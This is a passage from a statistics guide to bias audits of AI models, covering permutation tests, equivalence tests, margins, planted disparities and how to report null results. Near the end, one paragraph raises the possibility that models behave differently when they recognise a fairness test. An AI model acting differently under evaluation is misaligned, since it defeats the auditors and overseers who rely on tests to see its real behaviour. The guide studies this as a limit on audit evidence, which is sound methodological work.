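The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an auditor who starts out 90% sure that the gap exists, perhaps because similar models have had one.

| Power against the gap | Probability of a gap, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 88% |
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% |

A non-significant result from a test with 20% power to detect a gap barely lowers the probability that the gap exists. The eight-résumé audit has about 14% power to detect a gap of 3.5 points, so its non-significant result lowers the probability of such a gap only from 50% to 47%.

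These figures are averages over all non-significant results, but the probability of the suspected gap also depends on the size of the observed gap. With 80% power, the suspected gap is 2.80 standard errors from zero. If the observed gap is exactly zero, the probability of the suspected gap falls from 50% to 2%. If the observed gap is 1.9 standard errors, the p-value is 0.057 and the probability rises to 80%, because 1.9 is much closer to 2.80 than to zero. The probability stays at 50% if the observed gap is 1.4 standard errors, halfway between zero and the suspected gap, where the p-value is 0.16. In a test with this much power, a non-significant p-value between 0.05 and 0.16 is therefore evidence for the suspected gap.

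A non-significant result is informative when the test had high power to detect a gap that matters and the observed gap is close to zero. A confidence interval for the gap reflects both conditions, and the auditor doesn't have to choose a single suspected gap or a starting probability to use it.

### A confidence interval from shuffled labels

A permutation test can check for a gap of any size, not only a gap of zero. To test whether a group A name adds 2 points to a score, the auditor subtracts 2 points from every group A score and runs the usual test. If the names do add 2 points, the subtraction removes their effect, and the remaining gap should look like one produced by shuffling the labels. The confidence interval contains every shift that the test does not reject. *Multiple conditional randomization tests for lagged and spillover treatment effects* (2021) gives this method for experiments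 in general.

Of the eight scores, group B always has 70, 71, 74 and 77. The table shows what happens to group A under six assumed shifts.

| Assumed shift | Group A scores after subtraction | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 78, 81, 84, 87 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| −5 | 77, 80, 83, 86 | 4/70 = 0.057 |
| 0 | 72, 75, 78, 81 | 16/70 = 0.23 |
| 3.5 | 68.5, 71.5, 74.5, 77.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 61, 64, 67, 70 | 4/70 = 0.057 |
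| 12 | 60, 63, 66, 69 | 2/70 = 0.029 |

The test rejects a shift only if subtracting it leaves every score in one group above every score in the other. This happens for shifts below −5 or above 11 points, so the interval runs from −5 to 11. The data are consistent with a model that ignores names, but also with one that gives group A names an 11-point advantage or a 5-point penalty.

The confidence level is 97% because the interval misses the true shift only if the test rejects that shift, which has a probability of at most 2/70. The test's results for other shifts don't affect this probability, so the auditor can test any number of them without correcting for multiple tests. Glazer and Stark (2024) point out in *Fast Conservative Monte Carlo Confidence Sets* that, for the same reason, the auditor can use one set of random shuffles for every shift.

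Glazer and Stark also warn about software that searches for the shift at which the p-value equals 0.05. There may be no such shift, because the p-value changes in steps. Here it jumps from 0.057 to 0.029 at each end of the interval. Some search methods are designed for a smooth curve and can produce intervals that are too short, and a method that draws new shuffles for each shift it tries may never converge. The steps also make the interval sensitive to the confidence level, and at 94% it runs from −2 to 10.

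With few matched pairs, a 95% interval can be useless. The sign-flip test on four pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.125, so the 95% interval includes every possible gap. At 87.5% confidence, the interval for the four pairs runs from 2 to 4 points.

### The constant-shift assumption

When we subtract the same number from every group A score, we assume that the names change every résumé's score by the same amount. Without random assignment, we assume instead that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift along the scale. Neither assumption can be exactly true near the limits of the scale. If the maximum score is 100, a name cannot add 11 points to a résumé that would otherwise get 95.

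If the effects vary, the interval supports a weaker conclusion. According to *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021), many one-sided tests that reject a constant effect also reject every pattern in which all the individual effects lie on one side of that constant. For the eight scores, the upper limit then means that the smallest name effect on any résumé is at most 11 points, and the lower limit means that the largest is at least −5. The name could still have an effect of 30 points on one résumé.

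A constant shift does not work for yes-or-no decisions, because a "yes" minus 0.05 is not a possible decision. With a large sample, the auditor can instead compute an approximate 95% confidence interval as the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Gao and colleagues found a non-significant gap of 0.16 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, and the interval runs from 0.40 points in the observed direction to 0.08 points in the other. It excludes a gap of 1.6 points, the size found in the field experiment on American employers, which could not be concluded from the p-value alone.

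### Power calculated from the observed gap

*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that a test's "observed power", its power calculated against the gap observed in the data, only restates the p-value. It therefore adds no support to an argument some researchers make after a non-significant result, that if observed power is high, the test would have detected a real gap, so there probably isn't one. The paper listed 19 journals with articles that recommended power calculations after an experiment.

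Observed power is the probability that a new result would exceed 1.96 standard errors if the true gap equaled the observed gap of z standard errors. At p = 0.05, z is 1.96, so the observed power is 50%. It falls to 22% at p = 0.23 and 10% at p = 0.5. In an ordinary test of a gap, a non-significant result therefore never has high observed power, so an argument that requires both never applies.

Researchers also use observed power to support significant results. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* (Rafi, 2019) criticises a trial of an antidepressant in heart patients that reported a p-value of 0.03 and an observed power of 89.7%. The standard calculation gives only about 58% for that p-value. Even the correct figure would add no information beyond the p-value, so Rafi recommends looking at the width of the confidence interval instead.

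Power against a gap chosen in advance does contain new information, but the minimum detectable gap is not an upper limit on the true gap. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the estimate is 2 and its standard error is 1.0255, so the result just misses significance. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data do not rule out a true value of 4, even though the test had 97% power to detect it.

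Using the power argument can also rank two audits in the wrong order. Suppose both find a gap of 2 points, with standard errors of 1.1 in the first audit and 2 in the second. The first could detect a gap of 3.1 points and the second only a gap of 5.6, so by the power argument the first is better evidence that there is no gap. But the first audit's p-value is 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the second, so it is stronger evidence that a gap exists.

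### Significant for one model but not for another

Chance can easily produce a significant gap in one model and a non-significant gap in another, which an auditor might report as bias in only the first model. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows this with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Suppose two models have these p-values, with gaps of 2.8 and 1.3 points and a standard error of 1 point each. The gaps differ by 1.5 points. If the two audits are independent, this difference has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, and a p-value of 0.28.

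Two models can also differ significantly from each other when neither has a significant gap on its own. If one model's gap is 1.5 points in favour of group A and the other's is 1.5 points in favour of group B, neither gap is significant, but the difference between them has a p-value of 0.03.

To compare two models, the auditor has to test the difference between their gaps. If both models scored the same résumés, the auditor can subtract one model's score from the other's for each résumé and shuffle the group labels of these differences. The null hypothesis is that the names affect both models' scores equally. Pairing the scores often makes the test more powerful than comparing separate audits. If the errors in the two gaps had a correlation of 0.8, the 1.5-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.28.

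In one experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, a significant effect, and that no demographic effect on the rankings was significant. When they compared the position effect directly with the largest demographic effect, the interval for the difference included zero. They therefore conclude that the position effect is comparable to or larger than any demographic effect, but not reliably larger.

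### Counting significant results in an audit of image generators

Counting each model's significant tests repeats this mistake on a larger scale. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* reports 360 shuffling tests, 72 for each of five image generators. Each test compares 20 images of an object with 20 from a prompt that adds a group, such as "for women". The statistic is a divergence, which is zero if features such as colour and shape are equally common in both sets and grows as the sets become less alike. Of the 360 tests, 269 were significant at the 1% level. The table also gives each model's average divergence over the nine groups and a concentration score, which is 0 if features are spread evenly over their possible values and 1 if they are identical in every image.

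| Model | Significant tests out of 72 | Average divergence | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 70 | 0.315 | 0.547 |
| FLUX 2 Pro | 67 | 0.273 | 0.511 |
| Qwen Image | 62 | 0.241 | 0.633 |
| Imagen 4 | 52 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 18 | 0.216 | 0.401 |

Models with more significant results do not always show larger shifts. Imagen 4 has the second-largest average divergence but fewer significant results than FLUX or Qwen. Stable Diffusion XL's average divergence is about a tenth lower than Qwen's, but it has less than a third as many significant results. For prompts that mention men, the two models' average divergences are 0.190 and 0.189, yet seven of the eight objects were significant for Qwen and none were for Stable Diffusion XL. At least one of Qwen's significant divergences was 0.129 or lower, while a divergence of 0.230 was not significant for Stable Diffusion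 XL.

This is probably because Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL produce more varied images. Two random sets of 20 varied images differ considerably by chance, so the shuffled divergences are large and a real shift is harder to detect. Chance differences also raise the raw divergences, especially for models with varied images, so comparing them does not reliably show which model has the larger shift. Stable Diffusion XL's true shift may be well below Qwen's, although the 54 non-significant results do not show that it is zero.

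Some of the variety also comes from images that don't follow the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL was instructed to show a single product and no people, but 56.4% of its images broke these instructions. A model that doesn't reliably follow "no people" may not reliably follow "for women" either, and a version that followed prompts more closely could have a larger gap.

### Whether a test can detect the absence of bias

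In their paper on sentence embeddings, May and colleagues warn against using the number of significant associations as an absolute measure of bias, and state that their test, SEAT, "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence." The same limit applies to a p-value on its own, because a p-value of 0.9 can come from a precise estimate close to zero or from a very noisy one.

A non-significant result can be evidence that an association is negligible if the interval around the effect size is narrow enough. When the auditor shuffles the labels of n names per group, the effect size has a standard deviation of √(2/n), so an observed effect of zero has a 95% interval of roughly ±1.96 × √(2/n). With eight names per group, the interval is ±0.98, which includes effects that researchers conventionally call large. With 32 names it is ±0.49, and with 800 it is ±0.10. If the auditor decided beforehand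 that effects below 0.2 are negligible, the result with 800 names would be good evidence that the association is negligible.

The evidence would still cover only one average, for names like those tested and one measure of similarity, so a model could have a bias that the test does not measure. May and colleagues are therefore right if "absence of bias" means no bias of any kind, but a large enough test can show that a particular gap is small.

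As part of a hiring audit, Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared ten groups of 40 first names used in the United States, one group for each combination of gender and five racial or ethnic categories. After correction for multiple tests, 29 comparisons were significant, all for Nemotron. They warn that the lack of significant results for the other three models does not mean those models are neutral. The warning is justified, because with 40 names per group, a single comparison has 80% power only against gaps of about 0.63 standard deviations or more. Correcting for the 45 possible pairs of groups raises that threshold to about 0.9, so the three models could have moderate gaps that the audit would usually miss.

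## Showing that a gap is small: equivalence tests and planted disparities

To show that a gap is small, an auditor has to change the null hypothesis. An ordinary permutation test assumes there is no gap, so an audit with too little data favours the vendor. An equivalence test assumes the gap is at least as large as a stated margin, and the vendor passes only if the test rejects that assumption. The auditor sets this equivalence margin, the largest gap that counts as negligible, before seeing the data.

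Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than some stated size. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that placing the burden of proof on the firm suits an audit because the firm controls the system under test. A firm with a fair system can also benefit, because an ordinary test can never confirm that the firm complies, and in a very large data set it flags gaps that the regulator tolerates.

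### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure splits the null hypothesis in two. With a margin of 5 points, the first hypothesis is that the gap is at least 5 points in favour of group A, and the second is that it is at least 5 points in favour of group B. The auditor tests each one and concludes that the gap is within the margin only if both tests reject at the 5% level, so the larger of the two p-values is the p-value for equivalence. Running two tests does not raise the error rate above 5%. The gap cannot favour both groups at once, so at most one of the hypotheses is true, and a false finding of equivalence requires rejecting that one.

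In large samples, the auditor can make the same decision from a confidence interval. The first test rejects when the observed gap is more than 1.645 standard errors below 5, and the second when it is more than 1.645 standard errors above −5. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −5 and 5. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove this result for comparisons of training methods. They recommend reporting the interval together with the margin, so that readers can see how much the decision depends on the margin.

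Arboretti, Carrozzo and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for equivalence*, describe a permutation version, which shifts the scores in the same way as the shuffled confidence interval. For the résumé audit, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the margin from every group A score.
2. Shuffle the labels and find the share of divisions with a gap as low as the remaining one, or lower. This is the first p-value.
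3. Return to the original scores and add the margin to every group A score.
4. Shuffle again and find the share of divisions with a gap as high as the new one, or higher. This is the second p-value.

The formula that Arboretti and colleagues print leaves out the extra 1 that counts the actual labelling. An auditor who uses random shuffles should add it.

For the eight scores and a margin of 5 points, subtracting the margin from group A's scores gives 67, 70, 73 and 76, which average 1.5 points below group B's. Of the 70 divisions, 20 have a gap at least that low, so the first p-value is 0.29. Adding the margin gives 77, 80, 83 and 86, for a gap of 8.5 points. Two divisions have a gap at least that high, so the second p-value is 0.029. The scores are evidence against a 5-point advantage for group B, but not against a 5-point advantage for group A. The audit therefore does not show equivalence.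 It does not show a gap either, since the p-value in the ordinary test is 0.23. The 90% interval runs from −2 to 9 points, so the auditor could claim equivalence only with a margin above 9.

For matched pairs, the auditor shifts each pair's difference by the margin and flips the signs. The four pairs with differences of 2, 4, 4 and 4 points give a p-value of 1/16 (0.0625) in both directions, the lowest possible with four pairs. With five pairs, the lowest is 1/32, so the auditor can show equivalence even though they can never show a gap.

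The constant-shift assumption applies here too, so yes-or-no decisions need the large-sample interval instead. If the groups differ in size and spread, the auditor should studentize the gap.

Choosing the wrong unit is as harmful in an equivalence test as in an ordinary test, but here the error can favour the vendor. If the auditor treated 100 identical answers to each of the eight résumés as independent, the 90% interval would run from about 3.1 to 3.9 points. That interval is inside the margin, so the audit would certify the gap as small, even though eight résumés are too few to measure it that precisely.

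### Samples too small to show equivalence

If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 9% more stimuli than an ordinary test needs to detect a gap the size of the margin. If the true gap is half the margin, the equivalence test needs nearly three times as many stimuli as when the true gap is zero.

Some designs have almost no chance of showing equivalence. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment that compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. With so few runs, the test had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Reaching 80% power would have taken about twelve runs per method, even if the two methods performed identically.

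Arboretti and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 12 observations per group and no true difference. The standard procedure found equivalence 23.5% of the time with a margin of 0.8 standard deviations, but only 0.1% of the time with a margin of 0.4. They propose relaxing the 5% threshold for each of the two tests until the procedure finds equivalence 5% of the time when the true gap equals the margin. For a margin of 0.4, this raises the threshold to 18.5% and the power to 7.6%. For a margin of 0.001, the threshold is 52% and the power is 5.02%. That is barely above the 5% rate when the true gap equals the margin, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the gap is smaller. An auditor does better to keep the 5% threshold and report that the data are inconclusive.

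Arboretti and colleagues' first example shows why the strict version is reasonable. It compares the sulphur content of two batches of raw material, and the equivalence test passes only with a margin of at least 0.92 standard deviations. With 20 measurements per batch, the true difference could be almost that large. They object to the result because the measured contents were similar and an ordinary permutation test gave a p-value of 0.22, which they take as a sign of "substantial equivalence".

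### Four outcomes

An auditor who runs both an ordinary test and an equivalence test can get four combinations of results. The table illustrates them with the eight résumés and three models from Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, assuming a margin of 1 percentage point for the models.

| Audit | Gap | 90% interval | Margin | Significant gap? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.36 | 1 | No | Yes |
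| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.67 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.87 to 2.38 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Eight résumés | 3.5 | −2 to 9 | 5 | No | No |

The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash is statistically significant but negligible by this margin. Both results can hold because a gap can differ from zero and still be smaller than 1 point. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, call such a difference "practically insignificant". With enough data, any small nonzero gap is expected to produce this result.

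For GPT-3.5-turbo, the whole interval is above 1 point, so the audit shows that the gap exceeds the margin. If the margin were 2 points, the interval would extend both above and below it, and the gap would be statistically significant but not clearly large enough to matter. Huang and Hooker therefore use three verdicts. A system passes if the interval is entirely within the tolerance and fails if the interval is entirely outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "Insufficient Information", which does not count as a pass and means that more data are needed.

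*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also distinguishes detectable gaps from unacceptable ones, but it tests whether a gap in a harmful direction exceeds the tolerance. When data are scarce, this kind of test will usually fail to show a violation, just as an equivalence test will usually fail to show compliance. A regulator therefore has to decide which side has the burden of proof when the sample is small.

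### Who sets the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models. On a common scale, the average gender bias was 0.03 for four American models and 0.02 for five Chinese ones. The equivalence test comparing these averages was significant with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.044) but not with 0.08 (p = 0.084). Guey and colleagues call the margin "a judgment call" and describe the result as fragile. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the data could have obtained either result.

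Margins can come from regulators. Huang and Hooker took two tolerances from existing guidance, a price gap of 5% and a ratio between groups of at least 0.80, and an insurer had to meet both to pass. They tested car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, all for the same standard driver, and every company failed. After adjustment for risk and for location in Chicago, quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents were minorities. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration because the data describe areas rather than individual customers and the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk.

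The two tolerances differ widely. A ratio of 0.80 allows one group to pay up to 25% more than the other. USAA Casualty's interval of 8% to 11% more would have met only the ratio tolerance, while Metropolitan Property and Casualty's interval of 37% to 49% more would have met neither.

The audited firm sometimes sets the margin itself. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of its own software, which handles requests to approve medical treatment in advance. Before the audit, the company set a tolerance of 5 percentage points, which it judged to be the smallest difference that matters in this work. It used 95% intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90%. But a firm has an interest in a wide margin, and a 5-point gap in error rates would mean 50 extra errors per 1,000 requests in one group.

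A published effect can also supply the margin. Lakens gives an example from psychology, where a small study reported that people judge others more harshly after seeing organic food. A larger replication set its margin at 0.48 standard deviations, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, and found a difference significantly smaller than that (p = 0.004). This casts doubt on the original finding, but it does not show that a smaller effect would be harmless.

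When there is no other basis for choosing the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes the limits of a small study clear, but it is a poor fit for a bias audit because an auditor with a smaller budget would get a wider margin.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, derive the margin from other models. They score the target model and a set of baseline models on the same questions, and set the margin at 2.81 times the standard deviation of the baseline models' average scores. With eight baseline models, they found that DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's own website deviated from the others on questions about China, while the same model on Amazon's servers did not.

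A margin of this kind does not measure harm. If every baseline model favoured group A by 6 to 10 points, a new model with an 8-point gap would pass. Adding one extremely biased model to the baseline would widen the margin for every other model. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that their method does not establish how biased any model is in absolute terms. The method is more useful for political questions with no agreed neutral answer, or for checking whether a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one. For a gap between two groups of applicants, zero is an obvious reference point, and there is little reason to replace it with the industry average.

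Their equation also reverses the null hypothesis, defining it as a difference smaller than the margin. Two one-sided tests could never both reject that hypothesis, because the difference cannot be both above the upper limit and below the lower one.

The best margins are based on consequences for people. In an invented trial of meditation for back pain, Harms and Lakens use a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because earlier research found that patients start to feel "slightly better" at that point. Huang and Hooker similarly call for margins that reflect the cost to consumers. In a hiring audit, the auditor can translate a score gap into lost jobs. In An and colleagues' experiment, a gap of 0.303 points lowered Black men's chance of being hired by 1.4 percentage points. At that rate, a seemingly small margin of 1 point would allow a hiring gap of more than 4 percentage points.

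### An audit with margins fixed in advance

Vohra and Ravikiran used published effects as margins in their September 2026 audit. In Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models allocating charitable aid had favoured minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

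They sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four candidates, with ties allowed. The analysis used regression, not shuffling, with terms for the profile, the name and the set of candidates to account for repeated use of the same material. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons (four groups, three fields and three formats) remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

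The equivalence tests make this null result more informative. One margin was 0.090 rating points, the advantage Lukk had found for Black applicants. The other was 0.067 rank positions, the penalty for Asian applicants. The table shows the results for Black and white names in hiring. The bound is whichever end of the 90% interval is farther from zero.

| Outcome | Estimated gap | Bound | Margin | p-value for equivalence |
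|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Ranking, 150 sets of candidates | 0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 | 0.325 |
| Ranking, 750 sets of candidates | 0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.013 |

The rating gap is only just within the margin and is probably not zero. Its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092 points in favour of Black names. The lending gap was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which would be clearly significant in a single test. Neither gap was significant after correction for 36 comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the data fit a small, consistent advantage for Black names in ratings, about half the size that Lukk reported.

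The first ranking experiment in hiring was inconclusive, so the researchers added 600 sets of candidates, and the test on the larger sample showed a gap smaller than the margin. They disclose that they decided to add the sets after seeing the first estimate, but they had already fixed the margin. The margin also comes from a different comparison, the penalty that Lukk had found for Asian applicants for aid. The test therefore shows that the gap between Black and white names in hiring is smaller than that penalty, but it does not rule out such a penalty for Asian names in hiring.

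The results for the lending and triage rankings remained inconclusive. Their standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083 positions, so the 90% intervals extended about 0.077 and 0.137 positions on each side of the estimate. Both distances exceed the margin of 0.067, so even an observed gap of zero could not have shown equivalence.

The yes-or-no decisions had no equivalence margin, but the interval still gives a range of plausible gaps. In hiring, models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

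### Planted disparities

A mistake in the audit can make a gap look small. If a program matched names to the wrong scores, the measured gap would be close to zero, and with enough data the system would pass the equivalence test. An auditor can check for such mistakes by planting a disparity, which means adding a gap of known size to the data, and seeing whether the analysis recovers it.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted four gaps in their triage rankings:

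| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps. The estimates for the two smaller ones were close to the planted values, but their intervals include zero, so the analysis could not distinguish them from no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that the check works for gaps of 0.25 or more but not for gaps of the sizes in dispute, and they rely more on the equivalence tests. Three of the four estimates are 0.02 too low, possibly because the rankings already contained a chance gap of −0.02 before the planting.

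Planting a gap in the outputs tests only the analysis, so it would not reveal that a filter had removed the names before they reached the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) planted a gap in the model itself. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments after randomly flipping some of the training labels, with a probability that depended on the group. The classifier's AUC was about 0.14 lower for the Black group than for the white group. They then used an audit method to look for this gap by querying the classifier.

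Guey and colleagues used a looser check, adding six older or smaller models to their ten. This raised the share of score variance explained by differences between models from 0.5% to 10.8% on BBQ, a question-answering test of stereotypes. BBQ can therefore respond to differences between models, but the check cannot show whether it measures them accurately, because their true size is unknown.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original aid applications on their five models. Both gaps had the same direction as before, at −0.064 rank positions and 0.193 rating points, but both intervals include zero. These results weakly support their suggestion that something in the aid material caused the original reversal.

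### What equivalence leaves open

Lakens stresses that a finding of equivalence applies only to the measure used, and that another measure might reveal a meaningful effect. Guey and colleagues found large differences between measures of gender bias. On BBQ, all ten models scored within 0.01 of zero because they nearly always answered that the question could not be settled. An equivalence test on these scores alone would have found the bias of all ten negligible. But when the same models wrote descriptions of imaginary people, they leaned towards male stereotypes by 0.57 on average. When they were asked to choose between equally qualified candidates, nine did so, and they favoured women by 0.37.

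The order of candidates also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the positions so that each group appeared equally often in each place. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest group gap that their hiring test could not rule out. If an employer's software always listed one group's candidates first, it could therefore produce a gap that the audit would miss, because the rotation averaged out the effect of order.

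Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. They usually recognized sets of identical applications as a test of fairness or bias. They described single applications that way 0% of the time and sets of candidates of varying quality 2% of the time, and the main results come from those two formats. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models choose from a list of possible purposes instead, they picked fairness testing for 70% of the sets of varying quality, but also for 74% of similar sets with no difference between groups, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer. The 0% and 2% figures are reassuring, although a model's description of a request may not reflect everything that affects its behaviour.

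Two rewordings of the rating instruction had little effect on the gap between Black and white names in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran also conclude, on weaker evidence, that it makes no difference when a model submits its decision through a function call, the usual format in automated software. The shortlisting gap with function calls was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. This is not significant, but the interval includes gaps many times larger than the one in plain text.

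A small average gap across five models does not show that the gap is small for each model. In hiring rankings, the interval for Claude Sonnet 5 ran from −0.20 to 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a small follow-up with two models, turning it on reduced the rating gap from 0.075 to 0.009 points, so a result for one setting may not apply to another. Names were the only sign of race. Dialect, photographs or explicit statements might have different effects.

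### Reporting a null result

A report of a null result should let readers apply their own margin and see which gaps the audit could have missed. Lakens asks authors who claim equivalence to state the margin in the abstract. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends calling a null result underpowered when the effect of interest is below the detection limit. The template below covers both points, using the eight-résumé audit as an example.

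| Item | Entry for the eight résumés |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Mean score under group A names minus mean score under group B names |
| Unit and sample | Résumé; four per group, assigned by lot |
| Model and format | Exact model version, date, settings and full prompt; scores from 0 to 100 |
| Permutation test | All 70 divisions, two-sided, p = 0.23 |
| Gap and 90% interval | 3.5 points; −2 to 9 |
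| Margin | 5 points, with who set it, when and why |
| Equivalence test | p = 0.29; equivalence not shown |
| Minimum detectable gap | About 10 points at 80% power |
| Planted gap | 10 points added to group A; measured gap rises to 13.5, p = 0.029 |
| Not tested | Other names, cues, wordings, formats and models |
| Verdict | Inconclusive: an advantage of up to 9 points for group A remains plausible |
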